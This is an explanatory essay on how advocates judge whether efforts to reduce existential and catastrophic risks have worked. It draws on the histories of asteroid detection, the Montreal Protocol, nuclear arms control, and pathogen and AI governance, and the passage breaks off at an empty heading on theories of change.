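# Which strategies for reducing existential risk have worked, and how advocates find out

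## What advocates try to change and why success is hard to observe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and a standard example is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres or more across. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would count, even if the survivors rebuilt within a century. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. Mitigation means lowering the probability of a catastrophe or the damage it would do.

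Organised advocacy on these risks began with the scientists who built the atomic bomb, according to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023). In June 1945 a group in Chicago helped produce the Franck report, which predicted a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan, which came two months later. People from the same circle then founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, known for its Doomsday Clock. The Federation settled in Washington to be near the officials its members hoped to sway, while the *Bulletin* stayed in Chicago to educate the public, because its founders thought public pressure made politicians act responsibly.

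The philosopher Bertrand Russell tried both routes. His 1955 manifesto with Albert Einstein led to the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War in contact. Pugwash is an early case of expert outreach, meaning efforts to inform, persuade or organise specialists whose judgement or conduct affects a risk. Russell also helped set up the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and a smaller group devoted to civil disobedience. In 1972 the Club of Rome, a body of scientists, economists and officials, also warned about population, pollution and resource depletion, and in the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised the danger of a "nuclear winter". Research institutes founded this century, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, have studied the whole range of threats, including engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

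### Levels of outcome

These advocates all wanted a safer world, but they could directly influence only people and institutions such as a newspaper, a minister or a group of physicists. There are six levels of outcome between the first headline and a lower risk.

| Level | What changes | Where an evaluator can look |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People hear of the risk | Press coverage, audience figures |
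| Opinion | People come to think it serious, or to favour a remedy | Surveys |
| Political agenda | Officials and legislators spend time on it | Hearings, draft bills |
| Decision | A body with authority adopts a measure | Laws, treaties, company rules |
| Implementation | People carry the measure out and keep to it | Budgets, inspections, dismantled weapons |
| Lower risk | The catastrophe becomes less likely or less damaging | Estimates only |

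An effort can skip levels. For example, a scientist who persuades a defence minister in private doesn't need public attention. Success at one level also doesn't guarantee success at the next, as a hypothetical campaign illustrates.

Suppose campaigners in some country want a law requiring firms that sell made-to-order DNA to check every order against a list of dangerous pathogens. Four million people watch their documentary, and support for compulsory checks rises from 45% to 65% in the polls. Parliament holds two hearings and a member introduces a bill. A funder who read the campaign's annual report at this point would conclude that it was succeeding. Then the industry objects, an election approaches, and the government drops the bill in favour of a voluntary code. Two of the country's nine suppliers sign the code, and neither hires anyone to review suspicious orders. A buyer with bad intentions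 can still order from the other seven or from abroad, so the probability of an engineered pandemic has not changed.

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article by political scientist Steven Teles and policy analyst Mark Schmitt, describes a real campaign of this kind. For more than a decade, American environmentalists pressed for cap and trade, a system that limits total carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits within the limit. Their supporters included a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of well-funded groups that agreed on a single plan, and large businesses. The bill never reached the Senate floor. The campaign for health care reform used a similar strategy over the same years, and Congress passed its law in 2010. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that the difference may have been mostly luck.

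A decision can also be undone later. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous when it passed but was gradually undone over the following years, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took 2,692 of them out of service, as Beard and Bronson record, but had collapsed by 2020. An evaluator would have rated that treaty more highly in 1991 than thirty years later.

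### Obstacles to learning

Nobody can observe the level that matters most, the risk itself. Claiming that a campaign lowered a risk means comparing the world as it is with a counterfactual, what would have happened without the campaign. Medical researchers approximate the counterfactual by treating a random half of their patients and comparing them with the other half. Nobody can do this with a nuclear war, and a prevented catastrophe leaves nothing to observe. Giving What We Can's guide for donors, *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, acknowledges that there is no way to test whether an intervention prevents an existential catastrophe until the catastrophe happens, so donors to the causes it recommends must rely heavily on theory.

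Even narrow escapes can stay hidden. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine, who believed he was under attack, wanted to use a nuclear weapon, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, blocked him. The incident remained largely unknown until 2002, so anyone who studied how the crisis was managed before then was missing what may have been its most important moment.

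Researchers sometimes use old forecasts to estimate what would have happened without intervention. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years, and Kennedy himself thought there might be 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up, although by some estimates as many as 56 have at some time had the capability to start a programme. Beard and Bronson take the gap between the forecasts and the outcome as a sign that policy made a difference. This evidence is suggestive, but if McNamara overestimated how much other governments wanted the bomb, part of the gap reflects his error rather than the effect of policy. The gap also does not show which policy, treaty or group of advocates deserves the credit.

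There are also very few cases to learn from. Bennett, in a chapter on the historical risk of nuclear use for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. He finds no known close calls for the routes by which a non-state group might use a weapon. A trial of a job-training scheme can follow thousands of people, but an evaluator with thirteen incidents, spread across decades and different weapons, has little chance of separating the effect of a protest movement from the effect of better locks on warheads. Lessons from old cases can also become outdated. Teles and Schmitt recall that flooding Congress with telephone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but became nearly useless after every group started doing it.

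Success is also hard to attribute because a policy change can have many causes. Academic work at Dartmouth College on containing costs, years of round-table talks with small businesses, and political organising that had little to do with health all contributed to the 2010 health care law. Many groups will claim to have been the decisive force behind such a law, but Teles and Schmitt hold that no single organisation ever is. Historians and political scientists can narrow down the causes with methods such as process tracing, which tests rival explanations of one case against the evidence that each predicts. Even so, Teles and Schmitt think it almost impossible to evaluate a particular project, as opposed to a whole organisation or field.

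Long delays make success even harder to observe. A cause can lie dormant for decades while a few people keep it going, as the sociologist Verta Taylor found for the women's movement, and then move quickly when conditions change. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when an event makes decision-makers open to proposals they had ignored. On paper, a group that has spent fifteen years preparing a proposal for a window that has not yet opened looks the same as a group that is wasting its money. Interim goals help less than funders hope, because a modest first law may satisfy politicians that they have dealt with the problem and may also mobilize opponents. A theory of change, which is a written chain of steps from an activity to its goal, can therefore serve only as a loose guide.

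The past campaigns people remember are a biased sample. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) illustrates survivorship bias with a man who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have learned a lot. Histories of advocacy mostly have the same flaw. Writers start from a treaty or law and work back to the people who called for it, so they leave out campaigns that used the same tactics and failed. Most campaigns fail. Teles and Schmitt judge that even well-designed and well-funded efforts usually miss their more modest goals.

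Finally, much of the evidence comes from the advocates themselves, who have reason to overstate their own part. Asking their peers only partly solves this, because rivals for the same money judge them too harshly and friends judge them too kindly. The histories have the same problem. Beard works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Bronson headed the *Bulletin* when their chapter appeared. They write that the efforts they describe "had undoubtedly helped" to bring about the safer world of 1991. They may be right, but "undoubtedly" is a strong word given the difficulties described above. They are more careful elsewhere in the chapter, where they say that we may never know what the odds of a nuclear war really were.

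Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft, more like intelligence analysis than a clinical trial. They advise funders to support many efforts that are each unlikely to succeed, judge them together over the longest feasible period, and assess how well organisations adapt instead of scoring each campaign. This advice fits the obstacles well, but it relies on insiders' judgement, which outsiders cannot easily check, and the people who know a field best tend to have friends and a reputation in it. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a then-unresolved debate over whether, when and how to evaluate advocacy organisations.

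### Why survival so far proves little

Humanity's survival since nuclear weapons were first built in 1945 may not show that efforts to prevent extinction worked. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so anyone looking at the historical record would find that humanity had survived, whether or not those efforts helped.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Half of all possible histories then contain no eruption, 5% contain an eruption that humanity survives, and 45% end in extinction. People are alive to keep records only in the first two groups, where one history in eleven includes an eruption (0.05 divided by 0.55). Their records therefore suggest a chance of about 9%, which underestimates the true 50% by a factor of 5.5. If a disaster always kills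 everyone, survivors' records will never include one, however high the risk was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made the same argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) about events that could destroy the Earth.

Thomas thinks this is a mistake. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what the records would look like, whereas a real investigator has the records and needs to estimate the chance. Long survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and counting that evidence cancels out the correction for missing histories. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so her observations have no selection effect, and she would reasonably take a long quiet record as a sign of low risk. A human with the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise. Thomas acknowledges that this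 argument rests on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence.

His reply is persuasive for geology, where the record is very long, but it is less useful to advocates. The nuclear age offers only about eighty years of trials, and a low rate of disaster, however well established, does not show what made it low. Humans, for example, went some 200,000 years without being wiped out by an asteroid before anybody campaigned about asteroids. The missing-historian problem is smaller for nuclear war, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors to write about them. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence.

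The absence of nuclear war is still only weak evidence that campaigning reduced the risk. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 was 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of avoiding one. If the risk was the same every year, it was about 1.4% a year. If campaigning had halved that yearly risk, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 62%. Someone who first thought it equally likely that campaigning had halved the risk or had no effect should move from 50% to roughly 62% confidence that it had worked after learning that no war occurred. The same shift would favour anything else that might have halved the risk, such as deterrence or better warning systems.

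Luck may also explain why a catastrophe has not happened. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), Tegmark suggests that a global nuclear war might already have happened without Arkhipov, or without Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile alert as a false alarm in 1983. Neither man was acting for a campaign. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger. But the effects of luck and policy are hard to separate. *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a study of the war scares of the early 1980s, suggests that such escapes can make leaders more cautious afterwards. If so, a campaign may take credit for persuading leaders who were partly persuaded by a scare.

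## Establishing how far a risk is already being reduced

Advocates can learn little from humanity's survival so far, but they can find out where a risk stands today. A risk's state of mitigation is how far people already understand, accept, govern and reduce it at a given time. Seven questions establish most of it:

- Do decision-makers accept the danger? If they do, further warnings add little.
- Does anyone know a remedy, and what would it cost? Officials cannot adopt a measure that nobody has designed.
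- Who can act alone? One government can pay for a telescope, but it cannot disarm its rivals.
- Who loses by acting? People who stand to lose money or power will usually organise.
- Does the hazard already exist? Stopping people from building something takes different arguments from persuading its owners to give it up.
- Is there an agency or a treaty? A standing body gives advocates somebody to persuade and something to defend.
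- How fast is the hazard changing? A slow hazard leaves time to correct mistakes, while a fast one can make a new rule obsolete.

The answers matter because a measure usually needs several conditions at once. Suppose a law needs officials who accept the danger (90% likely), a workable remedy (90%), and consent from the industry that would pay (10%). If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is about 8%. An awareness campaign that convinced every official would raise that to only 9%, while a campaign that raised the chance of industry consent to 20% would double it to 16%. Real conditions are not independent, since a frightened public can also change what an industry will concede, but an advocate who works on the wrong condition can still waste years.

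Governments have begun to collect some of this information. A 2022 US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The resulting report from RAND (2024), a research organisation, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Asteroids and ozone depletion show how the answers can change over decades of work. Ozone depletion has dropped off most lists of such risks because the remedy worked.

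### Asteroids

According to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998), NASA's outside advisers suggested the topic of the agency's first study of the asteroid danger at a retreat in June 1980. By then spacecraft had photographed heavily cratered planets and moons, and astronomers had begun finding asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Popular histories often begin the story of asteroid defence with a different event from 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had killed off the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of rock in Italy rich in iridium, a metal rarer in the Earth's crust than in asteroids. Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in much of the history he describes, knows of no evidence that the Alvarez work prompted NASA's study.

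NASA then held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, where scientists and engineers concluded that an impact had a small but real chance of threatening civilisation. They also discussed a search telescope and nuclear explosives for deflection. The workshop's chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish the report. Little happened in Washington for eight years, although the experts' view of the danger hardly changed.

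The Alvarez hypothesis later helped by making the danger a respectable subject. Most researchers outside palaeontology came to accept it through two large scientific meetings, in 1981 and 1988, and geologists identified the crater in Mexico around 1991. But the organisers of the 1988 meeting at first rejected a talk on the modern danger proposed by Chapman and his colleague David Morrison, partly because they feared it would distract from the dinosaurs, and gave them space for a poster only after an appeal.

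In 1989 Chapman and Morrison published a popular book with a chapter on the Snowmass findings, and that June Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staffers. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for George Brown, who chaired the House science committee. The professional society of American aerospace engineers also lobbied for a better search. In September 1990 Dawson, at Brown's request, added wording to a NASA bill that ordered two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. Chapman calls his own chapter "a critical influence", though authors are poor judges of their own influence. His claim has some support, because Dawson had attended Morrison's briefing fifteen months before adding the wording.

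NASA's search study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed a telescope network that would take about 25 years to list nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. At the discovery rate of the time, this would have taken several centuries. Chapman gives the cost as $50 million for six telescopes and $10 million a year to run them, or about $300 million in all. The network would find 90% of these asteroids wider than a kilometre, and about three-quarters of all dangerous objects once comets are included. If none of the objects it found was due to hit soon, only the unfound quarter would remain a threat, so the estimated risk would fall by a factor of four. The search lowers the actual danger only because decades of warning would give people time to deflect an object or get out of its way.

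The deflection study did the cause more harm than good. At a closed workshop in Los Alamos in 1992, the weapons physicist Edward Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood promoted using missile-defence technology against small asteroids, which in Chapman's account burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Reporters suspected that Cold War weapons designers were looking for new work. Carl Sagan worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Wesley Huntress, who ran space science at NASA, saw the asteroid search as a rival to the basic research he preferred. NASA sent Congress short reports in 1993 without a press release, and funding for better searches, reportedly $1.5 million, shrank to less than $500,000.

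In July 1994 fragments of Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet that Shoemaker had helped discover, hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. While the fragments were still falling, the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue objects wider than a kilometre within ten years. In 1998 NASA adopted a target of cataloguing 90% of them. Advocates already had a costed plan when the impact created an opportunity to change policy. In 2005 Congress set a second target, 90% of objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, in a law named after George Brown.

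Searchers met the first target and missed the second. Mani, Erwin and Johnson's *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) reports that they had found over 90% of the kilometre-wide objects by 2010. It estimates that there are more than 25,000 objects over 140 metres, and that completing the search would take over 30 years at about 500 discoveries a year. Boslough (2016) says that some of the missing objects could disrupt the climate and kill billions of people, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025) refers to vast numbers of smaller asteroids that remain unfound. In 2019, an object about 100 metres wide passed within 70,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only a day before.

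In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft showed that an asteroid can be deflected. It deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by 32 minutes. A small change in speed, made years ahead, is enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth. Mani and colleagues caution that the method is still years away from being usable in an emergency.

Modest advocacy was enough here because nearly every answer was favourable. The United States could act alone and at low cost. NASA's planetary defence office was spending about $150 million a year by the early 2020s. No company or army depends on asteroids. Asteroids don't respond to what people do, and their orbits change so slowly that a catalogue made this year will still be useful in twenty years. The only obvious losers were scientists who wanted NASA's money for other work, and even their opposition held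 the search back for several years.

### Ozone

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

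Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The warning was based on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

Besides publishing their research, Rowland and Molina called publicly for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and Rowland testified to Congress. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned regulators. Spray cans were a good first target because consumers could easily switch to pumps, roll-on deodorants or sprays with other propellants. Many people stopped buying CFC sprays, the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, and the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the science in 1976. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

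Progress then stalled. Refrigeration, foam and solvents had no such easy substitutes, and growth in these uses offset much of the fall in sprays. New calculations in the early 1980s also predicted smaller ozone losses. American producers formed a lobby against further rules, and DuPont, the largest of them, wound down its search for substitutes. During these years advocates did mostly legal and diplomatic work. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the US environmental agency in 1984 to make it act, while the UN's environment programme kept governments negotiating. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

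Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In 1986 the American producers' lobby accepted international limits, and DuPont said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The companies also had a commercial reason, since they expected stricter rules at home and did not want European competitors to escape them.

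In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Four features of the treaty explain much of its later success: it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, required regular scientific reviews, and let members tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. When stronger evidence arrived in 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992, they changed the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to 1996.

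Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and governments have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. The treaty's scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring also detects violations. In 2018 scientists reported unexplained emissions of one banned gas. Later work traced much of the gas to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

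Evaluators can be much more confident about ozone depletion than about nuclear war, because they can measure the chlorine in the air and calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This is good evidence that the treaty worked, but weaker evidence of the advocates' effect, since the ozone hole might have led to a treaty anyway, though probably a later one with less science and diplomacy to draw on.

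Both histories fit lessons that Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville, Anthony Barrett and Gary Ackerman drew in 2022 from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. According to the summary in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), extreme severity may not be enough to motivate action. The eight idle years after Snowmass support this. People's incentives and outlook also shape how large they think a risk is, especially when the science is uncertain, as it was when CFC producers argued for delay. Success often depends on support from those who stand to lose, as it did with DuPont. Wider political conditions shape both the risks and the response, most of all with nuclear weapons.

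### Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the caps. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. When New START expired in February 2026, President Trump called for a new treaty instead, but the two governments had no replacement ready. Neither country was then legally required to limit these forces or let the other check them.

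Other nuclear agreements survive. *How to save the world*, a 2025 European Leadership Network handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, lists them alongside agreements on other risks. (The Network brings together past, present and future European leaders to work on security.) The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 signatories, including five of the nine nuclear-armed states. A treaty banning nuclear weapons has 94 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed.

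The safeguards for pathogens and AI are weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention has three people supporting its implementation and leaves enforcement mostly to its members. Companies that make DNA to order could screen what they sell, but Kinninmont and colleagues complain that safety may depend on a handful of laboratories voluntarily following good practice. For AI, they find no binding global treaty, only regional law such as the European Union's and a growing number of non-binding principles. They also disagree with many AI campaigners about what the danger is. In their chapter on AI, they call fears of a takeover probably "vastly unfounded" and put more weight on misuse, distrust and military applications.

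| Question | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do decision-makers accept the danger? | Yes: governments have planned around it since the 1940s | Partly: most have renounced biological weapons, but civilian research gets less scrutiny | Partly: some have legislated, but experts dispute whether extinction is a serious possibility |
| Does anyone know a remedy, and what would it cost? | Yes: limits and inspections cost little money, but each side must give up weapons it values | In part: screening DNA orders is cheap, but laboratories can increasingly make their own DNA | In part: developers can test and restrict systems, but cannot guarantee how more capable ones will behave |
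| Who can act alone? | Each state can make its own weapons safer, but deep cuts need rivals to match them | A state can regulate its own suppliers, but buyers can order abroad | A company or state can hold back, but competitors may carry on |
| Who loses by acting? | Armed forces, arms makers and governments that rely on deterrence | Suppliers and researchers, through cost and delay, and states that dislike inspection | Developers, investors and governments that fear losing a race |
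| Does the hazard already exist? | Yes: nine states have the weapons | In part: dangerous natural strains exist, and the means to alter them are spreading | In part: present systems cause harm, but a system able to end humanity is still a forecast |
| Is there an agency or treaty? | Many, but the last limits on the two largest arsenals have lapsed | One main treaty, with little staff and no inspections | No binding global treaty, so national and regional rules carry the weight |
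| How fast is the hazard changing? | Fairly slowly: new weapons take years to build, though there are more rivals than before | Fast: the tools keep getting cheaper and easier to use | Very fast: a rule can be out of date before it takes effect |

Unlike with asteroids, the people who could reduce each of these three risks are competing with one another, and some of them would lose by acting.

### Choosing a strategy

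If decision-makers doubt the danger, advocates should first establish that it is real, as the asteroid scientists did between 1981 and 1994. They need measurements, agreement among experts, and a few officials who will listen. Fame matters less; Morrison's audience was about 25 people. If officials already accept the danger but have no remedy to adopt, researchers need to supply one, preferably with a price and a timetable. The Spaceguard report provided this for asteroids. Much of the work on making AI systems safe also serves this purpose, because a law cannot require a guarantee of safety if nobody knows how to provide one.

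Advocates who face organised opposition need to bargain with it. The ozone campaigners began with the use of CFCs that was easiest to replace, and the treaty later made it profitable for companies to invent substitutes and costly for countries to stay out. By 1986, the prospect of equal rules for American and European firms probably achieved more than another public warning about skin cancer would have. Similarly, advocates for DNA screening should probably try to recruit the suppliers that already screen, because a compulsory rule would stop cheaper competitors from undercutting them.

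Where agreements already exist, advocates may do the most good by defending them. If an inspection system lapses, rebuilding it and training new staff can take years. Where nobody has built the hazard yet, a small group of specialists may be able to stop it before anyone has invested money in it. Some biologists hope to do this with mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules.

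Kinninmont and colleagues offer a longer list of strategies. They identify five blockers: rivalry between states, vested interests, short-term thinking, bureaucracies unsuited to the problem, and denial or disinformation. They propose six kinds of leadership to overcome these: new concepts, campaigning, coalition-building, institutions, changed incentives and better use of technology. They present the six as linked, so that advocates build a coalition around the idea of protecting future generations, get it into law and finally change what a government can be sued for. Most large campaigns do need several of the six, but an advocate with a small budget has to choose where to start. The list covers every risk without ranking the options for any of them. Knowing how far a risk is already being reduced gives the advocate a reason to choose one option over another.

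### Is nuclear risk easier to influence?

Sir Adam Thomson, then director of the European Leadership Network, and Paul Ingram, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the case for nuclear work to potential supporters in *Is traction on nuclear risk possible?* (2023). They argue that progress looks much easier on nuclear risk than on climate, AI or biological risks. The great powers already understand the danger and have negotiated many agreements about it. Inspectors can check missiles less intrusively than they can check laboratories or software. China, Russia and the United States could achieve a major reduction between them, whereas climate talks generally have to involve almost every country. Thomson and Ingram add that success could spread, because security officials who learn to bargain over warheads may later bargain over AI.

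The argument about verification is strong, because a missile silo is a large fixed object, whereas a dangerous biology experiment can look exactly like a vaccine project. The argument about the number of parties is weaker, partly because Thomson and Ingram suggest in their own notes that the future of uncontrolled AI arguably lies with just two states, the United States and China. If having fewer parties made a risk easier to control, AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons, which they clearly do not believe. A small number of parties makes talks simpler, but it also gives each party a veto. Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, expects nuclear weapons to threaten humanity for as long as nations compete for power and dominance, and existing institutions do not end that competition, however many there are.

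Thomson and Ingram also asked whether the great powers were more likely to regulate their AI race than to find a way forward after New START. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 was a disappointment. They also report that arms control departments and research funding have shrunk, and that experienced practitioners are at a loss now that there are nine nuclear states on six or seven sides, compared with four on two sides in 1962. Institutions built for a two-sided contest may be less useful under these conditions.

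Their best example of influence has the same limits. The Network says it played the leading role among non-governmental groups in obtaining a joint statement by the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers in January 2022. If so, that is impressive for a small organisation, since the five governments are rivals. But this is the organisation's own claim, and much more has to happen before a declaration lowers the risk. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and its leaders made repeated nuclear threats during the war.

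Existing institutions make it easier to know what to ask for and whom to ask, but they do much less to make governments agree. Advocates of reducing nuclear risk can request specific things, such as a return to the old caps, renewed data exchanges, or a review of each country's safeguards against accidental launch, and can check whether governments have done them. This is an advantage over AI, where people still argue about what a good agreement would contain. Kinninmont and colleagues also argue against fatalism, pointing out that governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the middle of the Cold War. But the fact that nuclear risk is easier to influence doesn't mean advocates are likely to succeed soon.

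### Cases that do not fit

Whether a treaty is in force can be a misleading guide to how far it reduces a risk. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it needs have refused. It still has an organisation that monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and Kinninmont and colleagues found in 2025 that all countries seemed to be keeping to it. The Biological Weapons Convention is in force but has almost no staff to support it. An evaluator who checked only whether each treaty was in force would wrongly rank the Biological Weapons Convention higher.

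Governments signed a treaty to halve CFC use before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole and before industry had substitutes for every use. The treaty helped produce those substitutes by giving companies a reason to look for them. Advocates who wait for a complete solution before asking for any rule may therefore wait too long. Acting early also carries a risk, because a deadline does not guarantee that anyone will invent a solution in time. Chemists looking for CFC substitutes had a much better idea of what they needed than AI researchers do.

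Climate campaigners have had a treaty, widespread public acceptance and many workable remedies, but they have not achieved a result like the Montreal Protocol's. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 50 countries, cited by Kinninmont and colleagues, 80% of people agreed that the world was heading for environmental disaster without rapid change, yet 72% said they were already doing everything they could. Climate remedies also threaten different groups. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest could sell the replacements. Oil and gas companies, by contrast, accounted for only 1% of the world's clean energy investment, according to a 2023 report by the International Energy Agency, and whole states depend on oil revenue. How many lose from a remedy, and whether they can earn a living from it, seems to matter more than whether anyone loses.

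Volcanic risk is the hardest case for the seven questions. No industry opposes reducing it, and officials accept that volcanoes erupt. Mani and colleagues put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption, the size of Tambora in 1815, at about one in six this century. A kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth about once in 700,000 years, or roughly one chance in 7,000 per century. The asteroid would do more damage, but the eruption could cut harvests across the world. Even so, scientists have monitored only 27% of eruptions with instruments on the ground.

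Mani and colleagues explain the neglect mainly by a belief that little can be done about eruptions. That cannot be the whole reason, because monitoring and evacuation plans are neither exotic nor very expensive. Many volcanoes are in countries with few resources, so those best placed to act often cannot afford to. The questions also leave out whether any group has both the skills to do the work and an interest in getting it. For asteroids, astronomers wanted telescopes and aerospace engineers wanted missions, and Chapman records that the public noticed this. DuPont eventually had a similar interest in ending CFCs. Advocates should therefore consider who would gain from action as well as who would lose.

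## Setting goals and measures before a campaign starts

Once advocates know the current state of a risk, they have to decide what to change and what would count as failure. They can do this more honestly before a campaign starts, because afterwards almost any result looks like progress to the people who worked for it.

### How one group of lawyers chose its work

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, describes in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) how lawyers who work on existential risk plan what they do. His three-year study centred on the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020. He watched 59 of its online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, and interviewed 53 people there and at other organisations. The formal planning he saw is unusual. He cites a 2008 finding by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode that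 only 14% of public interest law organisations had an extensive formal process for making decisions.

Most such lawyers start from a cause they already care about. The project's members tried to start without one and compare problems by three criteria from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglect is how little attention it already gets, which matters because the first few people to work on a problem usually each achieve more than the thousandth. Tractability is how far extra work can reduce the problem at an acceptable cost.

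At first the members focused on engineered pandemics, partly because they thought lawsuits could stop unsafe laboratory practices. They considered AI highly important and just as neglected, but harder to influence. When governments began to take an interest in AI, the members judged it more tractable and moved most of their attention to it. Neglect is the hardest of the three criteria to interpret, since few people may be working on a problem because nobody has found anything useful to do about it.

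After choosing a cause, the members worked backwards from an end goal, a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". Their own report called this goal far too vague to guide decisions. One chain of intermediate goals led back from it to policymakers who know and value research on existential risk, then to personal contacts with those policymakers and colleagues in government careers, and finally to contacts with groups that already lobby, which a small office can start making right away.

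They also compared each proposed action with the alternatives, including doing nothing. When the United Nations invited comments on a declaration about future generations, Bliss saw them debate at length whether their comments would change the text and what else they could do with the time. Some reminded themselves that the $5,000 spent on an event could instead save a child from a preventable illness. But one interviewee warned that a group has to commit to a path for some time instead of changing direction every few weeks.

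After the five months of formal observation, Bliss kept attending meetings and contributed to the project's strategy. He agrees with its members that existential risk matters, and he invited them to comment on a draft of his article. He acknowledges that his warm relations with them probably influence some of his interpretations. His study is good evidence of how these lawyers reason, since few outsiders get such access, but it cannot show that their method works. He did not compare their results with those of groups that plan less carefully, and confidentiality kept many of their projects out of the article.

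### Writing a theory of change

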